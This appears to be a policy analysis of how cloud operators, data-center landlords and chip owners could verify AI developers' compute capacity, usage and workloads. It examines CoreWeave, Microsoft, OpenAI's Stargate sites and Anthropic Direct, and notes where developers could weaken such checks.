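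Readings of chip activity would give a much better usage claim on managed clusters. But the customer's code runs on the same machines as the monitoring tools, so a dishonest developer could try to feed the tools false values. An auditor could compare the readings with power draw, which CoreWeave can measure from outside the operating system. Customers also get their own copy of the measurements. CoreWeave's *More visibility, fewer issues* promises them the same view that the company has, so an auditor could ask both for measurements from the same hour and look for differences.

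Without managed software, CoreWeave would have to estimate usage from power and network traffic. That estimate might be close to the total available. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs keep a huge backlog of low-priority experiments to run whenever machines are free. If the chips are busy most of the time, capacity multiplied by hours is a fairly good approximation of usage, and an auditor would mainly need to rule out long idle periods.

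The two arrangements differ greatly for workload claims. When CoreWeave runs Kubernetes, its systems handle each request to start a job and can log who made it and which resources it changed. Those records could show that one job held 20,000 chips for two months while thousands of others held eight chips for an hour. Dean and Larsen want developers to keep such a log themselves, and here CoreWeave could hold a second copy. But the developer names its own jobs and could start one long job and run its own scheduler inside it. CoreWeave also doesn't promise to keep these logs so it can supply them later, so a scheme would need a retention rule.

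Machine failures could reveal a training run even where the customer controls all the software. In a large run, thousands of chips work in sync, and the loss of one machine can stop them all until the developer restarts from a saved copy. Meta found that tens of thousands of chips can raise or lower their power use at the same time, changing a data center's consumption by tens of megawatts. If power falls across 2,000 machines moments after one of them fails, they were probably working on the same job. Serving a model to customers shouldn't produce this pattern, because the other machines keep working. No one seems to have tested how reliable this sign is, and a developer could make it less clear by giving waiting chips other work.

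CoreWeave also owns Weights & Biases, which it bought for about $1 billion in May 2025. Developers use Weights & Biases software to record how their training runs progress. Those records would show far more about a workload than its power draw would. But they are the developer's own data, and the developer decides what to put in them, so they would work better as something the developer shows an auditor than as evidence from the host.

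CoreWeave's independence from its customers is doubtful. Its largest customer provided almost half its revenue in early 2026. In March 2025 it gave shares worth $350 million to an unnamed "strategic customer," presumably OpenAI, which signed its first contract with CoreWeave that month. CoreWeave does have some advantages over Amazon, because it doesn't compete to build frontier models and it rents to most of the companies that do. A false report favoring one customer would harm several others, and CoreWeave could lose their business. Its contracts and any legal order would determine whether it may disclose what it sees.

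### When Microsoft rents from CoreWeave and rents the chips out again

Microsoft, probably still CoreWeave's largest customer, is also a cloud company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Microsoft acquires some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. If Microsoft provided 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, it paid about $935 million, enough to rent roughly 144,000 chips for the whole quarter at $3 per chip per hour. CoreWeave can confirm that those chips exist and that Microsoft has them, but it may not know whether Microsoft uses them for its own products or passes them to OpenAI or another developer. CoreWeave's engineers may learn who the final user is when something breaks, but an attestation needs a more dependable record.

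Microsoft knows its customers, but it doesn't run the building, own the chips or hold the original delivery records. A full account therefore needs evidence from both Microsoft and CoreWeave, but adding their figures can give the wrong total.

Suppose a developer rents 350,000 chips. It rents 50,000 directly from CoreWeave and 300,000 from Microsoft, which owns 200,000 of these and rents the other 100,000 from CoreWeave. The total a verifier counts depends on the reporting rule.

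| Reporting rule | CoreWeave reports | Microsoft reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company reports all the chips it supplies, directly or through another cloud | 150,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| Each reports only chips that it owns and rents directly to the developer | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| The company that deals with the developer reports | 50,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 |

The first rule counts 100,000 chips twice and the second misses them. Missing them is the worse error for a limit on compute, because a developer that appears to have too many chips will quickly point out the mistake, but one that appears to have too few has no reason to.

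The third rule gives the right total, although for 100,000 chips it relies on Microsoft, which doesn't operate them. CoreWeave could fill that gap by listing the serial numbers of all the chips it supplies to Microsoft. Microsoft would do the same for the chips it supplies to the developer, and the verifier would match the lists and count each chip once. The lists would need dates, since Microsoft can move chips from one customer to another. Nanos and colleagues call CoreWeave one of the only neoclouds that hasn't added other companies' chips to its own, so in other supply chains an intermediary may be renting from another intermediary.

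Matching serial numbers doesn't settle whose compute it is when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this work may take up to about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, which it puts at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The upper end would be around 435,000 H100e. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue since April 2026, and it may be unable to move the chips Microsoft uses for this to research. A limit on OpenAI's research compute could reasonably exclude those chips, but a rule about where a particular model may run would have to include them.

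### Would a scheme for the largest clouds include CoreWeave?

A scheme that covered only Amazon, Google and Microsoft would miss everything that developers rent directly from CoreWeave. CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's three main suppliers, alongside Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic began renting from it in 2026, and Meta rents from it as well as running its own fleet. Microsoft's reports would include the CoreWeave chips that developers rent through Microsoft, but the scheme would have no evidence from CoreWeave, which operates them.

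A threshold based on the size of each site could miss CoreWeave too. The revoked US executive order applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. By Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip, an average CoreWeave data center of 20 MW could power about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 GB200s. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100s would peak at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and the GB200s at about 5 × 10¹⁹, at most half the threshold. CoreWeave's biggest sites may well exceed it, but a developer could rent a lot of compute at sites that don't.

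A better threshold would be based on how much a company supplies to any one developer across all its sites. Egan and Heim's proposal already counts each customer's total this way. A threshold of 10,000 H100e would be low enough to matter, since that many chips at 40% utilization could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. It would cover CoreWeave and perhaps a handful of its competitors, such as Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. The duty should also fall on whoever operates the machines, even if another company owns them, because in March 2026 CoreWeave began offering to run its cloud platform inside customers' own data centers.

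## Stargate: OpenAI's sites and their many owners

Stargate is a $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its main partners are the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site to open, Oracle owns the chips and leases the data center from the companies that built it. OpenAI is Oracle's customer and does not own the machines.

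Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven US sites in April 2026, with a total planned capacity of more than 9 GW. Based on 2025 announcements, Oracle would own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two. OpenAI has since signed a lease for a much larger campus in Ohio and begun to develop one itself in Georgia. The companies have not named a cloud provider for either campus.

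### Who does what at Abilene

Crusoe, a data center developer that also runs a neocloud, designed and built the Abilene data center and operates the buildings. Investors supplied much of the money. Crusoe (2024) announced that funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl and by Primary Digital Infrastructure would "jointly sponsor" the first two buildings. Crusoe (2025) later announced a $15 billion joint venture of the three companies to fund the whole campus. The joint venture presumably owns the buildings. Crusoe leased the first two to a single large tenant it did not name, but Data Center Dynamics pointed to earlier reports that the tenant was Oracle.

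Oracle fills the buildings with Nvidia chips for OpenAI's use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e in November 2026. Some reports give 1.2 GW for the same site because they include cooling and everything else that draws electricity. Each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power and, according to Crusoe, about 50,000 chips.

Crusoe could confirm when each building opened and how much electricity it draws, which would support a rough claim about usage. Its investors could confirm that the buildings exist and who leases them, but they probably know little about the chips. The electricity comes from an on-site gas plant and the grid, so an auditor would need data from both to get an independent power reading. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to Oracle. Oracle can link those chips to OpenAI, and an auditor could compare Oracle's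 count with Nvidia's.

Oracle's public statements have already corrected outside estimates of the site. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings opened in late May. In September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. Epoch AI counts the remaining two as running since November, based on the pace of earlier construction. About a quarter of the 1,019,000 H100e is therefore an extrapolation, which Oracle could confirm or correct with a brief statement.

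The two companies' figures do agree well on the number of chips. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle reported delivering 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter that ended in August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which makes about 200,000 in six months. Epoch AI dates the opening of the fifth and sixth buildings to September 10, just after the quarter ended. At 50,000 chips each, those two buildings and the two that opened in May would hold 200,000.

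### How much Oracle can see

Oracle rents out its large AI clusters as bare metal and keeps customers apart with network hardware outside the customer's machine. It therefore knows which machines a customer has and how they connect, and it can measure traffic on its own network. Oracle also offers a program that monitors the condition of the GPUs, but it runs inside the customer's operating system, where the customer can switch it off. With the program off, Oracle is in much the same position as CoreWeave when a customer runs its own software. It is unclear whether OpenAI uses the program at Abilene or has negotiated different terms for such a large cluster.

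On its September 2026 call with investors, Oracle reported GPU utilization of 97.9%. This almost certainly means that customers were renting 97.9% of its GPUs, because Oracle gave the number alongside the prices at which customers had renewed their contracts, and few large AI data centers could keep their chips that busy. A rented GPU can sit idle, so an attestation would have to define "utilization".

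"Delivered" also needs a definition. Epoch AI assumes that when Oracle delivers a building, the chips in it are installed and ready to use. If Oracle sometimes counts machines as delivered when they still need weeks of testing, a capacity claim based on deliveries would be too high while the site was growing.

Oracle may not own every chip it runs. In mid-2026, Oracle reported that some large AI customers had paid in advance for GPUs or had bought GPUs themselves and supplied them to Oracle. This hardware came to $75 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the entire Abilene campus. Oracle did not name the customers. If OpenAI is one of them, a scheme that required chip owners to report would have OpenAI reporting on itself while Oracle ran the machines. Requiring the operator to report instead would avoid this.

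Oracle also has financial reasons to keep OpenAI happy. It raised $43 billion in debt in its 2026 fiscal year and expected to raise about $40 billion more in debt and equity the next year, and it needs large AI customers to keep paying for the data centers it builds with this money. But hiding a building full of chips at Abilene would be difficult, because Crusoe, its investors and Nvidia all have their own records. Oracle could more easily understate how heavily the chips were used, because Crusoe's power readings are probably the only records that would contradict it.

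### New Mexico: Oracle's chips, still to come

Oracle plans to play a similar role in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, on a campus called Project Jupiter. Oracle executive Pitcock (2026) confirmed in *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico* that Oracle is the tenant. The project tracker Cleanview reports that Oracle will lease the data centers from BorderPlex Digital Assets for 18 years, with OpenAI as the final customer. BorderPlex therefore likely owns the buildings, which it is developing with STACK Infrastructure, a data center company. STACK Infrastructure (2025) described the campus as part of Oracle's commitment to supply up to 4.5 GW of additional Stargate capacity.

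No chips are running yet at the Stargate site in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the future chips and projects 1,750 MW of IT power and 5,104,000 H100e at the end of 2028. That date is a cautious guess, which Epoch AI made by adding a year to the end date in a stormwater permit.

The projected number of H100e is even less certain than the date. Epoch AI expects the campus to use more efficient chips than Abilene, so the projection works out to more than twice as much computing capacity per megawatt. At Abilene's ratio, 1,750 MW would support only about 2.2 million H100e. Until Oracle orders and installs the chips, the planned power is a better guide to the site's size than any count of H100e.

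Once the campus opens, Oracle should be able to attest to capacity and usage about as well as it can at Abilene. Checking its figures against power use would be harder because an auditor would have no electric utility to ask. Up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells are planned to power the campus, and there are no public plans to connect it to the grid. Fuel cells of this kind usually run on natural gas, so an auditor could use the gas company's delivery records as a rough substitute.

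### Leasing from SB Energy in Texas and Ohio

SB Energy is a SoftBank company that develops power plants and data centers. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had chosen SB Energy to build and operate a 1.2 GW Stargate site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI is SB Energy's direct customer at Milam County, with no cloud provider between them.

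It is unclear who owns the Milam County chips. The 2025 announcements assigned the hardware to SoftBank. But Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of SB Energy's filing for its stock market listing, describes SB Energy as supplying the infrastructure up to and including the racks, while its customers provide the servers and chips. OpenAI could therefore own the chips or get them from SoftBank or a leasing company. SB Energy had no data center in operation when it filed in November 2026.

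In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy for a much larger site, the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. Reports give its size as either 8 GW or 10 GW. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) uses 10 GW in its headline, while *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) uses 8 GW in its headline and 10 GW in its text. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised SB Energy, describes a 10 GW data center in which OpenAI takes 8 GW of IT power (*Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, 2026). Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) explains most of the difference.

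| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 GW | The new power generation planned for the campus |
| 8 GW | The IT power that OpenAI has leased |
| 4.25 GW | The part of the 8 GW for which Nvidia guarantees some of the costs |
| 0.8 GW | The first part, which OpenAI expects in 2028 |

Only the 8 GW figure is comparable to Abilene's 824 MW. The Ohio campus would have almost ten times Abilene's IT power, and its first part would be about as large as all of Abilene. The 4.25 GW is the capacity that NVIDIA's guarantee covers, not a construction phase as Lilly presents it. NVIDIA has an option to extend the guarantee to the remaining 3.75 GW (NVIDIA, 2026).

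Construction should last until 2032, according to OpenAI (2026), but the project still needs permits, financing and new power plants. SB Energy's filing classifies all 8 GW as contracted and not yet under construction. OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available.

The companies also appear to disagree about who will operate the site. OpenAI says that SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia says that OpenAI will build and operate the "AI factory". Both can be true if SB Energy runs the building, power and cooling while OpenAI runs the computers. This fits the division of work in SB Energy's filing. OpenAI would then be both the cluster operator and the developer. It could still hire a cloud company to run the machines, but no one has announced such a plan.

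The owner of the Ohio chips is undisclosed. Nvidia will be the only supplier and expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of its systems on the first 4.25 GW, so it seems to plan to sell the chips. The buyer could be OpenAI or a financing company that leases them to OpenAI.

Nvidia would be a good source for a capacity claim because it will know how many chips it delivered. It expects one generation to be about 1.5 million GPUs, but it also expects the site to go through several generations over the 20 years, so its delivery records would soon be out of date. An auditor would also need to know when the older chips left Ohio and where they went, since OpenAI could keep using them at another site.

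### Georgia: a campus OpenAI develops itself

In July 2026, OpenAI announced Project Camellia, in Effingham County, Georgia. *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (Abdullahi, 2026) calls it the first data center whose design and development OpenAI will lead. It would have four buildings on 1,400 acres, according to *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (W.Media, 2026).

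OpenAI is contracting with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. This would power the whole site, including cooling and other equipment. If those used the same share of the power as they do at Abilene, about 2.2 GW would be left for the computers.

OpenAI is developing the Georgia campus but may not own it. *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (OpenAI, 2026) lists financing and the "operating model" among the matters that still need significant work. An investor could own the buildings and lease them back to OpenAI. A cloud company could also run the cluster, which might leave better evidence of usage at the Georgia site than at the Ohio one. If the company owns and runs everything itself, the main outsiders will be Georgia Power and whoever sells or leases OpenAI the chips.

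Georgia Power's meter would be a valuable source because the utility is independent of OpenAI and would measure the electricity it supplies to the whole site. But OpenAI has promised to cut the site's consumption when demand on the grid is high, so a sudden fall in power might not mean that a training run had ended. To tell the difference, an auditor would need the utility's records of when it had asked for cuts.

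### Could anyone still make a usage claim?

The table shows how the arrangements differ. "Likely" marks an inference from the companies' published roles.

| Site | Building owner | Chip owner | Cluster operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Likely the Crusoe joint venture | Oracle | Likely Oracle | Running: 824 MW of IT power |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Likely BorderPlex | Oracle (planned) | Likely Oracle | Under construction: 1,750 MW of IT power |
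| Milam County, Texas | Likely SB Energy | Unclear | Undisclosed | Under construction: 753 MW of IT power |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Undisclosed | Likely OpenAI | Contracted: 8,000 MW of IT power |
| Effingham County, Georgia | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Planned: 3,200 MW for the whole site |

Of these five sites, only Abilene is running, and Oracle can make a usage claim there. Oracle should also be able to make one in New Mexico. No cloud provider appears able to make one in Ohio, and it is unclear whether any could in Milam County or Georgia.

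The Ohio lease greatly reduces Oracle's share of the planned capacity. The five Oracle sites on Epoch AI's April list add up to 8.1 GW of total power, about 85% of the planned capacity. Adding Ohio and Georgia at their full announced size brings Oracle's share below 40%, leaving aside the compute OpenAI gets through CoreWeave and Microsoft. Most of this capacity is years away, and OpenAI has changed its plans before. It dropped an expansion at Abilene that would have taken the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site instead.

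Together, SB Energy and Nvidia could produce a rough usage claim for Ohio, with Nvidia supplying the number of chips and SB Energy the power readings. SB Energy delivers infrastructure as far as the racks, so it may be able to measure power close to the chips. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* mentions service level agreements with customers, which give a landlord a reason to keep careful records of outages.

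Their claim would be much less precise than one from a company that runs the machines. Nvidia's 1.5 million GPUs for 4.25 GW come to about 350 per megawatt, so the first 800 MW in Ohio would hold some 280,000. They could provide about 610 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose that SB Energy's meters show the site drawing 70% of its full power on average, and that an idle chip and its share of the server draw 30% of what they draw at full load. Let *u* be the fraction of time that the chips work at full load, with the chips idle the rest of the time:

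0.7 = *u* + 0.3 × (1 − *u*), which gives *u* ≈ 0.57

The chips would then have worked for about 350 million chip-hours. But the power readings are equally consistent with every chip working the entire time at a lighter load, which would be 610 million chip-hours. Readings for the whole site would not help much, but hourly readings from each rack would narrow the range, because a rack that stays at idle power for hours can be told apart from a lightly loaded one.

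SB Energy is also a less independent witness than Oracle or CoreWeave. OpenAI owns part of it and accounts for more than 99% of its contracted data center capacity, at Milam County and in Ohio. SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, accounts for the rest. Nvidia is investing in SB Energy and could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI stopped paying its rent. That gives Nvidia a strong interest in OpenAI's finances but little reason to care how many chip-hours OpenAI uses for training. The best independent check would probably come from AEP Ohio, the utility building the transmission lines for the campus.

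OpenAI has already agreed to some outside scrutiny of its new sites. In Ohio it will publish a yearly report that covers energy use. A yearly total would give the average power draw, but it wouldn't show whether the chips were in use all year or ran at full load for six months and then sat mostly idle. In Georgia it has promised a yearly public audit, by an independent firm, of its commitments on electricity costs, water and community spending. The same firm could collect Georgia Power's hourly meter readings and a list of the chips on site, which would be enough to support a rough claim about how much the chips were used, even if no cloud company ever worked there.

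## Anthropic Direct: leaving the cloud provider out

Anthropic, Amazon's customer at New Carlisle, has also begun to lease sites without a large cloud company. It describes this program, called Anthropic Direct, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. A company has to file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus for investors, before it can sell shares to the US public.

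Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and puts them in buildings that other companies run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that partners find the land, secure the power, manage the data centers and lease the compute to Anthropic. In the best-documented deal, however, the chips come from one company and the buildings from several others. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first site opened in 2026 and that Anthropic names the neocloud Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. A cloud company can therefore still be involved, but as a contractor that doesn't own the chips.

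### Its share of Anthropic's spending

No one seems to have published a total for Anthropic Direct, and the closest figures overlap with others.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $900.9 billion | All of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, through 2045 |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) |
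| $321.4 billion | Leases of all kinds that Anthropic had signed by June 30 and that had not yet begun |
| $125.2 billion | Five years of rent under Anthropic Direct, excluding interest |
| $125–150 billion | Google-designed chips for 2028–2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments |

The total comes from a November 10 amendment, which EconoTimes covered in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Sean added up the cloud minimums in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Forlini's figure of $125.2 billion may be mainly for chips, because Anthropic's chip leases run for five years and some of its building and power contracts run for 20.

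Early press totals were lower, partly because Anthropic signed more contracts afterward. Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories in the filing overlap, so adding them double-counts some of the money. One possible reason is that a company can record a contract for a dedicated cluster as a lease even when a cloud company owns and runs the machines. The $321.4 billion may therefore include some cloud computing.

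Subtracting the three cloud minimums from the total leaves about $625 billion, or 69%. Anthropic Direct's share must be smaller than that, because the remainder also covers smaller suppliers. If the $125.2 billion is correct and falls within the total, the program makes up at least 14%.

Its share of current spending is much smaller. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of compute that quarter came under short-term commitments. That leaves at most about half for longer contracts, including those with Amazon and Google. For now, cloud providers could attest to most of what Anthropic uses.

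### The company that owns the chips

AI XPV Platform buys racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and leases them to Anthropic. It is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the assets and debts of a particular transaction. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, set it up (Quartz, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the deal works. Investors led by Apollo's funds committed to lend the vehicle $34.5 billion, in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and the vehicle uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

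The racks in this first deal will draw more than 1 GW, but the platform could own far more. Apollo (2026) says it is designed to provide over 20 GW to frontier AI labs through 2028, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI among the intended customers.

An Anthropic subsidiary also leases equipment directly from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent. Anthropic blacked out parts of the published contracts, including the price of each block of chips. It is unclear how much of this equipment overlaps with the vehicle's.

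### The Fluidstack sites and later leases

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Introl's *Anthropic's $50 Billion Data Center Plan* describes data centers in Texas and New York, built with Fluidstack and due to open in 2026. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified five Fluidstack sites with 1,428 MW of IT power, about 38% more than New Carlisle had in October.

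Each site has its own project company, which borrows money to build the data center and then owns it. Data center developers such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 sponsor these companies. Fluidstack leases the finished space and subleases it to Anthropic. Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner, a 378 MW site that TeraWulf is developing, runs for ten years. Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying, and could take over the lease.

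Anthropic also pays Fluidstack for "deployment and operating services" at Lake Mariner. It is unclear whether these services cover only power and cooling or also include repairing the racks and running the network. If Fluidstack runs the network, it could observe about as much as CoreWeave does when a customer runs its own software.

Anthropic's more recent deals don't appear to involve Fluidstack. In July 2026, TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 MW in Hawesville, Kentucky, directly to Anthropic (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing TeraWulf's filings). TeraWulf plans to deliver the space in late 2027 and early 2028. In August, Anthropic announced a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, an investment company owned by Singapore's government. The two investors will own Theseus Infrastructure, which will "develop, operate and lease" data centers to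 Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). The partners gave no sites or sizes (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*).

| Arrangement | Building owner | Chip owner | Cluster operator | Who could attest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Fluidstack sites, 1,428 MW | Project companies | AI XPV Platform, for the first 1 GW or so | Possibly Fluidstack | The vehicle for the number of chips; Fluidstack for power and perhaps network traffic |
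| Hawesville, Kentucky, 401 MW | Likely a TeraWulf subsidiary | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | TeraWulf, for space and power |
| Theseus sites, size undisclosed | Theseus, owned by Macquarie's funds and GIC | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Theseus, for space and power |

Anthropic may run some of the clusters itself. In June 2026, Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report that Anthropic planned to "lease and operate" data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases.

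### When the host is a competitor

Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also need compute for their own AI products. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, which could help them compete against it. Forlini presents Anthropic Direct as a way to depend on them less. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* also describes direct leasing as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers.

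A prospectus has to list anything that might seriously hurt the company, so the warning isn't evidence that a supplier has misused what it knows. The concern is still reasonable, because a cloud company needs to hear about a large order long before it delivers the chips, and it can estimate from the order how fast the customer expects to grow. Amazon's Nitro System doesn't solve this, because it hides Anthropic's data but not how many machines Anthropic rents.

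A cloud provider's claims about a customer's capacity and usage depend on information that the customer might prefer to keep from a competitor. Amazon can tell a regulator how many chips Anthropic has because it sees this information, but that visibility also gives cloud customers a reason to leave.

An attestation scheme could make this worse if it required Amazon or Google to collect more detailed measurements, such as the hourly activity of each chip, because they would learn more about a rival. Sending the measurements to an auditor in a form the host can't read would avoid this. A scheme that placed duties only on cloud companies would also give developers another reason to leave, since they could escape it by leasing directly. But a developer that wants rivals to believe its promises has a reason to keep some compute with a host that can vouch for it.

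Anthropic's deals suggest that limiting what competitors can see of its computing isn't its main concern. Google designed the chips in AI XPV Platform's racks and supports the rent at the Fluidstack sites, so it can probably estimate how many TPUs Anthropic will have there, though not how heavily Anthropic uses them. Anthropic also keeps buying computing from competitors. Its minimum commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, and it rents chips from SpaceX, which also develops models.

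### Cost, supply and speed

Anthropic tells investors that it expects "long-term economic advantages" from Anthropic Direct. Its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, but Google and Amazon also offer multi-year contracts, so that price gap isn't a reason to choose Anthropic Direct. Comparing the cost of leasing the chips and buildings separately with the cost of renting both from a cloud company would be a better test.

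22V Research (2026) puts recent deals with two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, at about $16 million per megawatt per year. It puts a powered shell, a building with electricity but no computers, at $2 million. The debt behind AI XPV Platform allows a rough estimate of the cost of adding chips to that shell. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest takes $8.2 billion a year. For 1 GW:

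chips ($8.2 billion) + building ($2 billion) ≈ $10 billion a year, against $16 billion from a neocloud

Anthropic also has to pay for electricity, Fluidstack's fees and a return for the vehicle's shareholders. Even if these came to $3 billion a year, direct leasing would be almost 20% cheaper than renting from a neocloud. The comparison is rough because the neocloud price is for Nvidia's newest chips, which may do more work per megawatt than the TPUs. But a saving close to this size would be reason enough to lease directly, even if cloud companies could see nothing.

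Supply probably matters even more now. Anthropic tells investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it has underestimated its needs before. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Anthropic's coding and office products surprised the company in 2026. Caution may explain part of the shortage. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. Unlike a wish for secrecy, a shortage also explains why Anthropic rents from competitors while it builds alternatives to them.

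Direct leasing increases supply by giving Anthropic access to sites and power connections that smaller developers already control. It also lets Anthropic reserve buildings before it chooses chips. Anthropic describes its strategy as securing data center capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A building lease signed today may therefore not indicate which chips the building will hold, so an auditor can't calculate computing capacity from it.

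Anthropic has a strong financial reason to hurry, because each server that starts running sooner could be very profitable, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. But direct leasing isn't clearly faster than the cloud at any one site. Amazon had seven buildings running at New Carlisle about nine months after construction began, while the Kentucky site won't be ready until more than a year after TeraWulf announced the lease. Epoch AI sees the advantage in working with several developers at once, but this is hard to separate from the benefit of greater supply, since more sites in parallel also means more compute.

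Supply seems to be the strongest of the four reasons today, and cost seems the most likely to last. Speed mostly makes the need for supply more urgent, and visibility matters least. A more discreet form of cloud attestation would remove that last reason to leave, but it probably wouldn't bring much of this compute back to the cloud.

### What a landlord or a chip owner could attest

AI XPV Platform could support a good capacity claim for its own racks. Like CoreWeave's lenders, its lenders hold the chips as collateral, so they have reason to check that each delivery is real. The loan records should show the type and number of chips at each of the 16 or so stages. If AI XPV Platform gave a regulator a lower number, it would conflict with these records.

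But these records leave out chips owned by anyone else. The five Fluidstack sites have room for 1,428 MW of equipment. If the vehicle's racks use 1 GW, other chips could fill more than 400 MW. The landlords could use the power available in each hall to set an upper limit on the total, and Fluidstack could list the racks it has installed. A full count would need all of these records.

An auditor would also have to know about every site, and securities filings don't reliably disclose them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Only four of 18 relationships appeared by name on both sides. For example, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name the cloud company Akamai, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it. Theseus and other private landlords may not publish any filings. An auditor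 could ask Anthropic for a complete list of its landlords and compare it with its rent payments, but would be relying on Anthropic's own accounts.

The chip-leasing vehicle can provide almost no evidence of usage. Anthropic pays for the racks whether or not it uses them, so its payments are no more informative than a bill for a reserved cluster. A landlord can provide more evidence if it meters the power in each hall or rack. At some planned sites, on-site gas plants will supply the electricity, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel. Both sides then have a reason to keep accurate fuel records, which an auditor could use to estimate average power draw. As at OpenAI's Ohio campus, power draw alone would be consistent with a wide range of usage.

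Neither the landlord nor the vehicle could make a useful claim about the workloads. Hourly power readings might help tell training from serving, but Anthropic could mix the two in one building. The best record of its workloads is probably in its own software. Forlini describes an "orchestration layer" that decides which jobs run on which chips across Anthropic's cloud providers. An auditor would want the logs from this software, but they aren't an attestation because they belong to Anthropic.

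The same kind of software would also make it easier to move work away from the cloud. Suppose Anthropic promises to cut its training by a third, and Amazon confirms that activity at New Carlisle has fallen by that much. If the site had been running at full load, the cut would free about 350 MW. Once all five Fluidstack sites are running, they would have room for about four times that much work. Anthropic could move the training there, and Amazon's statement would still be true.

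## Colossus: an owned cluster that also hosts rivals

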